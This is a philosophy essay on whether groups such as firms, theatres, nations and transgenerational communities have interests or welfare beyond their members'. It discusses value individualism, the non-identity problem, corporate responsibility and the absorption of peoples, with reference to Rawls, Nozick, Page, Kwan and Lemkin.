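Shareholders can often waive their company's interests, which suggests that those interests may really belong to the shareholders. Many philosophers take a similar view of all groups. They accept value individualism, the view that only individuals ultimately matter and that groups matter only through them. On this view, a village school is worth saving only for the sake of its pupils, its teachers, the other villagers and anyone else its closure would affect.

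Value individualism is a claim about what ultimately justifies our choices. People often confuse it with a claim about what exists, that there are only individual people and "the court" is just a name for some of them, or with a claim about welfare, that things go well or badly only for individuals. Value individualism could be true even if both of those claims were false.

List and Pettit hold value individualism without relying on either of the other claims. They think group agents are real and have desires, which is all that the simple desire theory of welfare requires. But they think a group agent's powers and rights should depend on what those powers and rights do for individuals. They don't have to decide whether a firm can have welfare, since on their view that welfare wouldn't count for its own sake.

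Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, accepts value individualism but thinks we should sometimes assess how groups are doing. When some societies changed the roles of men and women at home and at work in the twentieth century, they also changed the options of women who weren't yet born. Nobody could have listed those women, so it made sense to ask how women were doing as a group. A study that measured a policy's effects only on individuals would miss this. But the group here is a substitute for people nobody can identify yet. If we knew how every present and future woman would fare, we would no longer have Lyon's reason for looking at the group.

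### Who gets the benefit of a sacrifice?

A famous argument for taking individuals as basic relies on the separateness of persons. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) uses it against utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare. A sensible person will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society, so that one person's loss is acceptable if others gain more. Rawls thinks they can do this only by imagining a spectator who takes on everybody's desires and weighs them as a single person would. He concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

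Robert Nozick argues more bluntly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that society is not a further being that can make sacrifices for its own later benefit. There are only different people with their own lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain to avoid worse pain later. Making some people suffer so that others can benefit more is different, because it harms one person for the sake of others. Nozick says that talk of an overall social good covers this up, and he hints that this may be deliberate.

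If a city floods one farm to save ten others, one farmer loses and ten gain. It's hard to deny that no larger person both loses and gains, but it doesn't follow that flooding the farm is wrong. Thomas Nagel replied, in an essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981), that we don't need "the silly idea of a social entity" to weigh one person's gain against another's. It's enough to believe, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one. Utilitarians believe this, and most of them are also value individualists.

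Nozick also assumes, without argument, that there is no larger subject. Rawls similarly prefers not to suppose that society is an organic whole with a life of its own. If Schwitzgebel is right about the United States, the assumption is false. But a conscious country would make little difference to a conscript who dies for it. Even if the war makes the country happier, the conscript, though part of the country, had a life of his own and doesn't receive its happiness. The comparison with the dentist still fails, because the one who suffers isn't the one who benefits. The separateness of persons is therefore a reason not to sacrifice people even for a group that has welfare, so it can't show that no group has any.

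The argument also does not imply that people are selfish. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls points out that a person's interests are always the interests *of* a self but need not be interests *in* oneself. Someone may care more about her church than about her own comfort. A value individualist can count the church's collapse as a loss to her, but not to the church.

### Better for every member, worse for the group

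Suppose three partners run a small theatre. In outcome A, they stage difficult new plays. In outcome B, they hire the building out for weddings, which makes each of them better off, all things considered, but is bad for the theatre as a theatre. We add the theatre's own good, weighted by *w*, to the partners' welfare.

| | Welfare of each partner | The theatre's own good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
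| A | 5 | 10 | 15 + 10*w* |
| B | 6 | 2 | 18 + 2*w* |

A scores higher than B if 8*w* is more than 3, that is, if *w* is more than 0.375. If *w* is 0.5, for example, A scores 20 and B scores 19, although B is better for every partner.

A smaller weight fixes this case but not the general problem. If *w* is 0.01, the theatre's fall from 10 to 2 still lowers the total by 0.08, more than the partners' combined gain if each gains 0.02. In 2001 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a general version of this result. Under mild assumptions, any method of ranking policies that gives weight to something besides individuals' welfare will sometimes rank one policy above another that is better for everyone.

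Many people take this as a refutation of the idea that a group's good counts separately. They accept the Pareto principle, which implies that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone. To choose A, we would have to tell three people that each must live a worse life, even though no one else would benefit.

But "everyone" here leaves out the theatre. If the theatre has welfare, there are four subjects, and B is worse for one of them. The Pareto principle, applied to all four, doesn't rank A and B. So we can't use the example to show that groups have no welfare, or that their welfare doesn't count, without already assuming it. The example is more of a problem for people who think that a flourishing theatre has impersonal value, meaning that it makes the world better without being good for anyone.

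They can appeal to Larry Temkin's book *Inequality* (1993), which attacks the assumption behind the objection. This assumption, which Temkin calls the Slogan, is that one situation can't be worse than another if there is nobody for whom it is worse. One of his counterexamples comes from Derek Parfit. If we use up the world's resources, people in two hundred years will have poorer lives. But our policy will also change which people are born, because it affects who meets whom and when they have children. Those who live in the depleted world would not have existed otherwise, so if their lives are worth living, the policy isn't worse for them. The result still seems worse. Temkin also thinks it would be bad if wicked people fared better than saints, even if this were worse for nobody.

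These are good reasons to doubt the Slogan, but they give little support to the view that the theatre itself counts. An individualist can avoid Parfit's example by restricting the Slogan to cases where the same people exist either way. The restricted Slogan still applies to the theatre, because the same three partners exist in A and B. The case of the saints and sinners is harder to set aside, but it concerns whether individuals get the welfare they deserve, and someone could care about that without giving any weight to theatres.

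Another way to avoid this problem is to count the theatre's good only as a tie-breaker, when two outcomes are equally good for individuals. A can then never rank above B. But even the smallest gain to a member would outweigh the ruin of the group, and few collectivists would be satisfied with giving the group's good so little weight.

### Counting twice, and speaking for the nation

Adding a group's good to its members' also risks counting the same thing twice. On partialism, a university department's welfare consists partly in how its members fare. If you make an important discovery, your gain counts once for you and again for the department. We can avoid this by leaving out the part of the department's good that consists in its members' welfare, as in the theatre's figures. On the independent view, we don't need to leave anything out, because the two goods don't overlap.

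It is also hard to know what is good for a group. A person who is badly off can usually say so, but we hear about a nation's needs from people who claim to speak for it, and they may have their own reasons for saying it needs a war. The Nazis taught Germans that the individual was nothing and the nation everything. Lovett and Riedener discuss the Great Leap Forward, when the Chinese state mobilized people to melt down their pots and pans in backyard furnaces to make more steel. The wider campaign led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

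This history is a good reason to distrust officials who invoke the nation's interest, but it isn't much evidence about whether nations have interests. Governments also sacrifice people for other people. China's leaders presented the Great Leap Forward as a route to plenty for the whole population, a kind of benefit that value individualists count. A firm ban on sacrificing people without their consent is a better safeguard than value individualism, because it applies whether the supposed beneficiary is the nation, other citizens or future generations.

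### Can a company be guilty but have no rights of its own?

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level, yet the law held no individual responsible in proportion to the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that the company itself can be responsible in such cases, provided that it can make moral judgments and act on them, has the relevant information and controls what it does.

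If a company can be guilty, it may seem fair that it should have rights too. List thinks it can have rights, but only derivative ones. Doctors have certain special rights because society benefits from their having them. Similarly, a company needs rights to own property, hire staff and sign contracts, and these are justified if the system serves people's interests. A company could have non-derivative rights only if it mattered for its own sake. On this view, the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which extended certain free-speech rights to corporations, was right only if it serves human society, and List finds it contentious whether it does.

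List compares several criteria for what matters for its own sake. Membership of the human species would exclude animals. Agency would include British Petroleum and self-driving cars, and moral agency would include companies but exclude great apes. He concludes that the capacity for felt experience is necessary, and he thinks animals have it but companies don't. On his view, both groups and individuals can bear responsibility, but only individuals have underivative rights.

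On this view, it may be unclear what punishing a company means. If nothing is bad for the ferry company, a fine hurts its shareholders but not the company. List could reply that a fine only needs to frustrate the company's aims and make it run safer ferries. That is enough for deterrence, though perhaps not for someone who thinks the guilty deserve to suffer.

Briggs and the philosopher Carol Rovane have asked how well List and Pettit's realism about group agents fits with their individualism. In *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, Briggs is fairly sympathetic. Many philosophers of mind think that thoughts depend on the brain but don't reduce to it, and Briggs suggests that List and Pettit can draw on such views to argue that groups are fit to hold legal rights and responsibilities. Briggs objects to what they say about the value of granting groups those rights and responsibilities.

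Rovane's challenge is more fundamental. She argues that when a philosophy department deliberates as one, some of the thinking in its members' heads belongs to the department's point of view, not to theirs. One human being can also contain several agents, as when a teenager reasons from one point of view in a traditional immigrant home and from another at an elite high school. Rovane concludes that every agent, whether a department or a person, exists because somebody makes the effort to deliberate as one, not by nature. If so, List and Pettit can't treat human beings as natural units and groups as artificial ones.

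This would be a problem for anyone who thinks that individuals matter because they are agents. It is less of a problem for List, who thinks felt experience is what matters. Rovane accepts that a human being normally acquires a single point of view on experience without trying, so even if the teenager contains several agents, only one person feels the toothache.

### What do you owe an orphanage?

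Even if organizations have no underivative rights, we often seem to owe them things. Lovett and Riedener imagine that the Galveston Orphans Home gave you a wonderful childhood and that you are now a successful lawyer. If the home has made bad investments and writes to ask for help, you seem to owe it something.

The simplest individualist explanation is that you owe a debt to the staff who raised you. Lovett and Riedener give three reasons to think this explanation is incomplete. First, the staff may have left, as in the case of the broken contract at Oxford. Second, they may only have been doing their jobs, which on the usual view creates no debt of gratitude. Third, if you owed the whole debt to them, you could settle it by sending them flowers, just as you could make up for a broken promise to Oxford by adding to its professors' private wine collections.

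Saying you owe it to the home itself causes different problems. If claims on us come from agency, then organizations, being agents, should have a weighty right to life and a right to vote. If claims come from welfare, organizations have either the full range of them or none, depending on whether they have welfare. Lovett and Riedener suspect that no principled theory would give organizations claims to gratitude and promise-keeping but not to life and the vote.

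As with Oxford, they conclude that you owe your help to the home's present members, because of their interest in its success. Normally your interest in keeping your money would outweigh theirs. But if something good has played a valuable part in your life, you should want it to do well, so your reluctance to help isn't a legitimate interest. This is why you should support the home that raised you rather than just any orphanage. The view also has consequences for politics. Citizens of a democracy take part in what their state does, so breaking a promise to the state can wrong them. A promise to a dictatorship has much less force, because most of its subjects either play no part in its decisions or carry them out unwillingly.

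The account fits the cases well, but, as with the enslaved chef, taking part does not benefit unwilling members. So if everyone who works at the orphanage is excellent at the job but would rather be elsewhere, you no longer seem to owe a debt of gratitude. You might still have a reason to donate for the orphans' sake, but anyone else would have the same reason.

Lovett and Riedener aren't purely individualist about value, because they explain the members' interest partly by the impersonal value of group agency, which they think is like the Grand Canyon's. But they are individualists about whom we can owe things to. Someone who thinks this way could prefer A to B for the theatre without thinking anyone owes the theatre anything.

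### When the team wins

So far, the argument has treated a group's good and its members' good as separate quantities. Wiland suggests that your welfare may partly consist in the welfare of the groups you belong to, which he calls top-down dependence. On this view, your department's success is good for you directly, not just because it pleases you or because you wanted it. Getting what you want might benefit you even when it has nothing to do with a group you belong to, as when you wanted scientists to call Pluto a planet and they did.

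Wiland's main example is a cross-country race between Arkansas and Brigham Young University. Each team has seven runners, but only its fastest five affect the score. Arkansas wins, and the sixth runners on the two teams finish in the same time. Brigham Young's sixth runner grew up in Arkansas, wanted Arkansas to win, and enjoys its victory as much as Arkansas's sixth runner does. The two women have the same relevant attitudes and the same individual achievement, but Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner benefits in a way the other doesn't, because her team has done well.

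It might be good for the Arkansas runner to belong to the team that won even if nothing is ever good for the team. Wiland himself points out that whether someone is playing baseball depends on facts about her team, but not on how well off the team is. Being one of the champions could depend on the team in the same way.

Wiland uses invented numbers to show that if your welfare and your department's each depend partly on the other, a benefit to one need not grow without limit. In his example, your welfare starts at 50 and the department's at 500, and a tenth of each depends on the other. A discovery raises your welfare by 20 percent, to 60. This raises the department's by 2 percent, to 510, which raises yours by another 0.2 percent, to about 60.1. Each round trip multiplies the percentage gain by 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1), so the extra gains quickly become negligible. If each depended entirely on the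 other, the multiplier would be 1 and the gains would never shrink.

Top-down dependence could also change the verdict about the theatre. Suppose that, leaving aside the theatre's good, each partner's welfare is 4 in A and 5.8 in B. If a tenth of the theatre's good is also part of each partner's welfare, each partner has 5 in A and 6 in B, as before. If the share is a quarter, each has 6.5 in A and 6.3 in B. A is then better for every partner, so a value individualist can prefer it without giving the theatre's good any weight of its own.

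Individualists who accept this can agree with much of what collectivists say. They can hold that the decline of a trade union is bad for its members even if they never notice, and take fairly literally the motto of the Industrial Workers of the World, "an injury to one is an injury to all." But they also have to accept that the union itself has welfare, which its members share in. Wiland thinks this two-way dependence is most likely in families, schools, unions and religious bodies, which exist to look after their members and whose members tend to identify with them. It is a less promising account of the good of a firm whose staff are only there for the pay.

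## Can a community spanning generations have interests?

Trade unions often outlive their founders, and a nation can last for dozens of generations. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British politician Edmund Burke argued that a state is a partnership in science, art and virtue. Because its ends take many generations to achieve, the partnership includes the dead and the unborn as well as the living. He contrasted it with a partnership to trade in pepper or coffee, which the partners can dissolve when they like. Burke thought the French revolutionaries had no right to dissolve the state in this way. Thomas Paine replied that Burke was defending the authority of the dead over the rights of the living.

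Burke's comparison of the state to a partnership doesn't imply that the state has interests of its own, because a partnership exists for its partners. But partners who have died can't receive their share of the benefits. If people worked in 1700 for something that nobody enjoyed until 1900, either only the later people benefited, or something that existed throughout, such as the community, benefited too.

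In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant thought that human reason can develop fully only in the species, because one life is too short. Earlier generations therefore seem to work for later ones, like builders of a house that only the last generation will live in. Kant found this strange but unavoidable, since each person dies and the species continues.

Johann Gottfried Herder, Kant's former student, disagreed with him. Herder held that happiness always belongs to individuals. He thought "species" was only a general concept except as it exists in individual beings, so he couldn't make sense of educating the species rather than the people in it. Sikka, in *On the Value of Happiness*, treats the nature of happiness as central to their dispute. Kant replied in his *Review of J. G. Herder's Ideas* (1785). He agreed that it would be absurd to say that horses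 as a species have horns although no horse does. But "the human species" can also mean the whole endless series of generations, and a series can reach something that none of its members reaches. A modern illustration is the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which equals 1 although no finite number of its terms adds up to 1.

That deals with Herder's point about logic, but not his point about happiness. Even if humanity achieves something that no generation achieves, the achievement may not be good for humanity. Kant himself thought nature cared less about whether people lived well than about whether they made themselves worthy of living well.

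The French philosopher Auguste Comte went further and founded a religion of humanity. In his *Catechism of Positive Religion* (1852), the object of worship is Humanity, a Great Being that consists of everyone, past, present or future, who contributes to its common life. Most of its members are dead and live on through their influence on the living. Comte left out people who only consume what others produce, so the Great Being isn't the same as the human species, and someone who contributed nothing could be miserable without being part of it.

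### What makes it the same community?

A nation can be worse off than it was a century ago only if it is still the same nation. Since all its members have been replaced, something else has to connect the nation then and now. Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, compares theories of what keeps a people in existence. Anna Stilz emphasizes its institutions, David Miller its culture, and Margaret Moore its shared political identity, which involves wanting to take part in a common project of self-government. Many people also think of nations as resembling extended families, in which parents pass membership on to their children.

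| What happens to the nation | If institutions make it last | If descent makes it last | If a shared project makes it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conqueror abolishes its government | It ends, unless other institutions survive | It survives | It survives while its members still hope to govern themselves |
| It splits into two states | It survives if one state keeps the old institutions | Both states have an equal claim to be it | It survives if one state carries on the old project |
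| It changes its language | It survives | It survives | It survives, if its members control the change |

Conquest is a problem for the institutional view. If institutions were all that mattered, the Polish nation would have ended when its neighbours finished dividing up its territory in 1795, and a new one would have begun in 1918. Kwan allows for a less strict view, on which a people can survive losing its institutions if other ties hold it together and it tries to get those institutions back.

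Defining a nation by descent has the opposite problem, because nations would then almost never cease to exist. Some people in Tuscany presumably descend from the Etruscans, but nobody thinks the Etruscan people still exists. Descent also leaves out immigrants, who can become full members of a nation without having ancestors in it.

When Czechoslovakia split into the Czech Republic and Slovakia in 1993, it couldn't have been identical to both, since they aren't identical to each other. Both joined the United Nations as new members, and neither took over Czechoslovakia's seat. The split is most naturally described as the end of the Czechoslovak state but not of the Czech and Slovak nations. If so, whether "the community" survived depends on whether the term refers to the state or to the nations.

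Most Irish people now speak English rather than Irish, and hardly anyone concludes that the Irish nation has been replaced. This counts against the view that a nation must keep its language to survive. Kwan presents Moore as holding that a people can survive a drastic change in language or culture if it keeps control of the change. The Irish case is awkward for this view too, because much of the shift to English happened under British rule.

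A shared project still seems the best of these criteria for peoples that govern themselves, or want to. But if a people lasts only as long as its shared project, then a people whose members gradually lose interest in governing themselves stops existing before it can fare badly for long. This makes it harder to say what happens to a people that another absorbs.

### What the dead wanted

People often say that a nation owes something to its past, meaning that it owes something to people who are now dead. The philosopher Janna Thompson bases her account in *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity* on these people's interests. She uses the term "lifetime-transcending interest" for an interest in things that happened before you were born or may happen after you die. For example, you might care how your grandchildren will fare, whether your political cause will succeed, or how your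 country remembers a war.

Thompson thinks it's hard to live a meaningful life without interests like these. Even a millionaire who buys a great painting and locks it away depends on them, because hiding it would be pointless if other people didn't want to preserve their artistic heritage. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler similarly argues that much of what we value depends on there being people after us.

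Thompson explains duties to the dead without claiming that the dead can be harmed. Many philosophers would rely on that claim, but she finds it problematic. In one example, Aunt Mabel wants a Christian burial with all her organs intact, and her only surviving relative is an atheist who thinks that usable organs should go to people who need them. The atheist wants survivors to respect his own wish to be a donor, so he has reason to support a practice of following people's wishes, and therefore to bury Aunt Mabel as she asked. On Thompson's view, the generations of a political community share a common good made up of practices like this one and the institutions that support them.

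All the interests in this account belong to individuals. The community matters because it lets people make demands that outlast them, and a value individualist can accept that.

Avner de-Shalit gives the community a larger role in *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), where he describes a transgenerational community whose members identify with and pursue a common good that they remain free to debate and revise. Belonging to this community is part of who they are, so they have reason to care about its future even though they won't see it. In *Future generations, obligations to* (1998), de-Shalit calls this communitarian approach perhaps the most plausible basis for obligations to later generations. The approach is less convincing for very remote generations. People in the year 5000 may have so little in common with us that we could hardly call them members of our community, but burying leaky nuclear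 waste under their homes would still seem wrong.

De-Shalit's account doesn't require the community to have welfare either. If membership is part of who you are, the community's decline may be bad for you without being bad for anything else.

A community's interests are easy to confuse with those of its past members. Thompson describes a city whose earlier generations spent a lot of money preserving historic buildings for posterity. The present generation prefers shopping malls and housing, so the council knocks the buildings down. Thompson thinks this harms the next generation, who lose the chance to value that heritage, even if they never miss it. It also defeats the hopes of the people who preserved the buildings. But neither is a loss to the city, which might be thriving.

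The two kinds of interest can conflict. Suppose a religious group founded a town on the condition that nobody would ever sell alcohol there. A century later the town is dying, and a brewery brings in enough jobs to keep the school and shops open. The founders would have opposed the brewery, but it is probably good for the town, if anything can be good for a town.

### People who would not otherwise exist

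The strongest reason to think a community has interests over time may come from the non-identity problem. One version of the problem is Derek Parfit's example of using up the world's resources, which Temkin borrowed. *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change* (Page 1999) compares two policies in a similar case. Under a Depletion Policy, people keep burning fossil fuels and later generations get no compensation. A Conservation Policy restricts emissions and invests in coastal defences, which leaves people alive now somewhat worse off.

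Suppose the world chooses Depletion, and Ana is born on a Pacific island in 2150. Her life is hard but worth living, with a welfare of 40. Under Conservation, Ben would have lived there instead, with a welfare of 70.

Ana would never have had Ben's life, so Depletion didn't deprive her of 30 points. As in Parfit's example, the policy affects who is born. McMahan points out in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* that even a couple who would have met anyway will have a different child if they conceive at a different time. Ana therefore owes her existence to Depletion, and it hasn't made her worse off. Ben can't complain because he never exists. The same reasoning applies to everyone else born that far in the future.

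Page shows that this leaves many of us with four beliefs that can't all be true:

- Choosing Depletion is wrong.
- A policy can be wrong only if it harms a particular person.
- A policy harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- The people who will live under Depletion would not exist without it.

David Heyd gives up the first belief and holds that we have no obligations of justice to the vast majority of future people. Others give up the second and say that Depletion is worse impersonally, because it's better if people with good lives exist than if different people with poor lives do. One could also replace the third belief with a threshold. If people need at least 50 for a decent life, Depletion harms Ana by leaving her at 40. Critics find it odd that someone at 49 would be a victim while someone at 51 wouldn't be.

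### Can the community be the victim?

Page's own suggestion is to change the second belief so that a policy can be wrong because it harms a particular group. He imagines the elders of a Pacific island meeting near the end of this century. The sea has covered part of the island, the soil has failed, and most of the young people have gone to the mainland, where they have to speak another language. The elders agree that the community is close to collapse. None of the islanders born long after the choice would have existed under Conservation, but the community would have. Suppose that Ana and Ben belong to it:

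| | Under Conservation | Under Depletion | Worse off because of Depletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive when the world chooses | They make sacrifices | They make few or none | Mostly not |
| Ana | Never exists | Has a hard life that is worth living | No |
| Ben | Has a good life | Never exists | No |
| The island community | Keeps its language and customs | Nearly collapses | Yes, if it has welfare |

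Page says little about why the community has welfare. He appeals to the common conviction that it is worse when many people from a small indigenous community die, and the community dies with them, than when the same number of unrelated people die. But an individualist can explain this conviction by what the survivors lose, and others can explain it by the impersonal value of a culture.

Page also argues that Thomas Scanlon's moral theory could include groups. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. For a being to count, things must be able to go better or worse for it, and there must be something it is like to be that being. Page sees no insurmountable barrier to a group having a point of view. But Scanlon's second condition seems to require experience, and a group can have a point of view, in the sense of official beliefs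 and aims, without feeling anything.

Page's answer doesn't require a non-reductive view of group welfare. If 1,000 islanders have a welfare of 40 each under Depletion, and 1,000 different islanders would have had 70 each under Conservation, the community's average is 30 points lower under Depletion. An economist who measured the community's welfare by that average would say that the community is worse off, although none of its members is.

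That makes what Kwan calls the "persistent individualist objection" more pressing. If a community matters only because of its members, and none of them is worse off, it's hard to see why its loss should matter. Kwan replies that we can care about a group for the sake of its members without knowing who they will be. School governors, for example, can fix a roof for pupils who haven't enrolled yet. But each of those pupils will be safer with a sound roof than without one, whereas Conservation makes nobody better off than they would otherwise have been. The example therefore explains how we can care about unknown people, but not why we should mind a loss that harms none of them.

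An individualist might appeal to impersonal value, but then the community is no longer needed as a victim. Kwan thinks the community still has an advantage here, because the impersonal view seems to lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. If an act is wrong only when it makes some person or group worse off, we needn't accept that conclusion. But this advantage depends on how a group's welfare relates to its members' welfare. If the group's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare, size can outweigh quality of life, as in Bradley's example. Crowding a nation with barely happy citizens would then be good for the nation, so the repugnant conclusion would still apply within it.

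If we instead measure the community's welfare by its language and customs, Page's answer can fail to identify what is wrong with a policy. A policy might leave both intact while making everyone on the island ill and poor. That policy seems wrong because people live badly under it.

Page also concedes that the non-identity problem arises for some groups. In 1755 the British began expelling the Acadians, French-speaking settlers in what is now Nova Scotia. Some eventually settled in Louisiana, where their descendants became the Cajuns. If the Cajuns are a new people, the expulsion can't have made them worse off, because they wouldn't exist without it. If they are a branch of the Acadian people, it may have harmed them badly. Their descent suggests that they are a branch of the Acadians, but their institutions suggest that they are a new people. Page expects such cases to be less common for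 groups than for individuals, because nations typically last many times longer than their members live.

### Who could complain for it?

The people who damage a community are often its own members. Kwan argues that a people has a duty to itself to look after the ecosystems of its territory, because it can't go on governing itself without them. The usual objection to duties to oneself is that one can cancel them at will. Similarly, a company's shareholders can unanimously approve a decision that would otherwise wrong the company. But the citizens alive today are only some of a people's members over time. Kwan argues that they can't permanently give up the people's right to govern itself while it continues to exist, because later members would have no say.

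This looks like an appeal to later individuals, but giving up self-government would also change which individuals are born, so most of them couldn't say that they would otherwise have had a vote. The argument avoids the non-identity problem only if the loss falls on the people as a whole.

Kwan accepts that a people may decide to dissolve itself. Suppose its members agree to disperse in fifty years, and until then they keep their institutions running and use up the territory's resources. They have met their duty to their people, because it will have no later members who need to govern themselves. Kwan adds that they may still have duties to whoever lives there next, and to other species. The result is slightly strange, because whether a people wrongs itself by using up its land can depend on whether it plans to last.

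Someone would also have to make the complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry of power, in which the living can affect future people's circumstances and even their desires, and future people can do nothing in return. Almost anybody can claim to speak for people who can't answer. In Paris in October 1851, for example, Comte announced that the servants of Humanity were claiming the general direction of the world "in the name of the Past and of the Future".

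A more modest option is to appoint an official. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Tremmel, in *Research Highlights*, favours offices that can propose laws rather than delay or block them. Such an official could speak for the island community without having to name an islander whom Depletion had made worse off, but would still need a way to tell what was good for the community. A parliament elected only by living people would make the final decision.

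## Is a people harmed if it is absorbed while its members prosper?

Page's islanders lose their community and also live hard lives, so it's hard to tell which of the two we are reacting to. A better test would be a case where a people disappears while all its members do well.

Suppose 2,000 people in a mountain valley have their own language, songs and spring festival, and think of themselves as a people. When a road opens to the richer lowlands, some of the young take jobs there, marry lowlanders and bring up children who speak the lowland language. Nobody pressures them, and the lowlanders welcome them. By the third generation, nobody speaks the valley language or thinks of themselves as one of the valley people. Everyone who would have existed anyway has a better life as a result, those who exist only because their grandparents left have good lives too, and nobody regrets what happened.

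Many readers will still feel that something bad has happened, but the reductive view does little to explain what. If the 2,000 members of the first generation have a welfare of 50 each, and the 600 remaining members of the second have 60 each, average welfare rises, then becomes undefined once no members remain. Total welfare falls from 100,000 to 36,000 and then to zero, but only because people who leave stop counting as members. A village's total would fall in the same way if half the villagers moved to the next village.

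### Who or what lost something?

One explanation is that the absorption harmed the people itself. If a people's good lies in its culture or common life, the valley people lost all of it, much as a person who dies loses whatever good they would have had in the future.

Another explanation is that some members lost out in ways the description leaves out. A third is that the absorption defeated the interests of earlier members. Suppose a woman spent her evenings teaching children the old songs so that the songs would outlast her. She had what Thompson calls a lifetime-transcending interest, which was defeated when her people were absorbed. Or the loss may be impersonal, because the world is worse without the valley's language and way of life.

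It's also possible that nothing bad happened. Most absorptions we know about involved conquest or contempt, and our feelings about those may influence how we judge a case that involves neither. Few people mourn the Jutes, who settled in Kent in the fifth century and whose descendants became English. That isn't strong evidence that their absorption was harmless, though, because few people mourn anyone from that long ago.

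We can test these explanations by changing one detail at a time:

- **Pressure.** The lowland government closes the valley school and hires only people who speak the lowland language.
- **Deceit.** Officials persuade parents, falsely, that children who grow up with two languages do badly in life.
- **Regret.** The last two speakers are sorry, in old age, that nobody will sing the old songs at their funerals.
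- **Lack of foresight.** Each family moves for its own reasons, and none imagines that the people will end. If they had foreseen it, they would have stayed.

The table shows how much worse each change makes the loss, according to each explanation.

| Change | Harm to the people | Harm to members | Defeated hopes of earlier members | Impersonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | No worse, unless controlling its own future is part of a people's good | Worse | No worse | No worse |
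| Deceit | No worse, with the same exception | Worse | No worse | No worse |
| Regret | No worse | Worse for the two speakers | No worse | No worse |
| Lack of foresight | No worse, unless its members' shared aims are part of a people's good | Worse, if frustrated desires harm people | Worse, if those who moved have since died | No worse |

Someone who thinks nothing bad happened in the original case can still object to the pressure and the deceit, because both are wrongs done to individuals. So if your sense of loss is weak in the original case but strong in the cases with pressure or deceit, it is probably about individuals.

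Free choice doesn't guarantee that nobody loses. Suppose there are 500 families. Each gains 5 units of welfare by moving, but every move reduces every family's welfare by 0.02, because the festival gets smaller and there are fewer people to talk to. A family that moves gains 4.98 from its own decision, so every family moves. Each then gains 5 but loses 500 × 0.02 = 10, and ends up 5 worse off than if everyone had stayed. The test case therefore has to stipulate both that people choose freely and that they end up better off.

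The four changes do little to separate harm to the people from impersonal loss, but two more may help. Suppose the lowlanders fall in love with the valley's language and songs and adopt them. The world then keeps most of what it would have lost, but the valley people is still gone. Or suppose the valley's way of life depended on a hereditary class of servants. The world may be better off without that way of life, yet its end could still be bad for the people, just as a police raid could be bad for a drug cartel. Many readers' sense of loss will probably shrink in both cases, which favours the impersonal explanation. The servant case is weaker evidence, because we also find it hard to feel sorry for a tyrant who dies, even if dying was bad for him.

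### When a people does well and its members don't

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, defend the idea that a group's interests differ from its members'. They focus on what they call encompassing groups, such as nations, tribes and some religious communities. These groups are too large for all their members to know each other. Their culture covers many areas of life and shapes the people who grow up in it. Membership depends on belonging and on recognition by other members, not on achievement, and it matters to people's sense of who they are. The valley people roughly fit this description, but fiction readers don't.

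Margalit and Raz hold that such a group may flourish because its culture does, without improving the lives of its members or anyone else. If an American moon landing makes the world admire the United States more, this is in the country's interest, but it doesn't follow that Americans benefit. A steep decline in a group's fortunes may also matter very little to its members. On this non-reductive view of group interests, the absorption could well be against the valley people's interests.

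But they deny that this matters much in itself. In their view, a group's interest matters morally because of what it does for individuals, so the interests of a larger group will usually matter more. They defend national self-government in the same way. People live well by succeeding in worthwhile pursuits and relationships, and they learn from their culture which ones are available and how to take part in them. If the culture decays, their options get worse. Their self-respect also suffers if others despise the group they identify with. Self-government is valuable when it protects people from these harms, and Margalit and Raz let the group decide whether to seek it because its members are usually best placed to judge whether the group needs it. Members may reasonably give up some income for the group's prosperity, but the right to self-government still rests on how much that prosperity matters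 to them.

They complicate this in a footnote by calling the prosperity of encompassing groups intrinsically valuable, and for that reason they decline to call themselves individualists in one sense of the word. The two claims are compatible if belonging to a thriving culture is part of a good life as well as a means to one. That would be close to Wiland's suggestion that a group's welfare can be part of its members' welfare. It would also mean that the end of the valley people matters morally only if it takes something good from somebody's life.

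### Genocide and the end of a people

Genocide is the obvious real comparison, because the crime is the attempt to destroy a people. The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word, wrote in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) that genocide is directed at a national group "as an entity" and that its perpetrators attack individuals as members of that group. He described a first phase in which the oppressor destroys the group's way of life and a second in which it imposes its own.

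Mass killing is one of several ways to destroy a people. The Nazis murdered enormous numbers of Jews and Poles, but they regarded Luxembourgers as related to Germans by blood and tried to absorb them. They made German the language of instruction in Luxembourg's schools and required people with foreign first names to take German ones. They let those who worked to promote Germanism keep their property and took it from those who refused. This absorption came with material rewards, and it differs from the valley case most clearly in its use of force.

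Lemkin gives two reasons why destroying a nation is so bad. The world loses whatever the nation would have contributed, and the act offends our sense of justice in much the same way as murder does. The UN General Assembly drew on both ideas in a 1946 resolution. According to *Adjudicating attacks targeting culture* (Abtahi 2021), the resolution compared denying a whole group's right to exist with homicide and added that genocide causes great losses to humanity.

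The comparison of genocide with murder seems to make the nation itself a victim. Taken literally, it suggests that a nation's free absorption might resemble a peaceful death, which is no crime but may still be bad for the one who dies. Lemkin didn't draw that conclusion. He distinguished genocide from voluntary assimilation, didn't think any group had a prior right to exist, and believed that human life was richer because cultures come and go.

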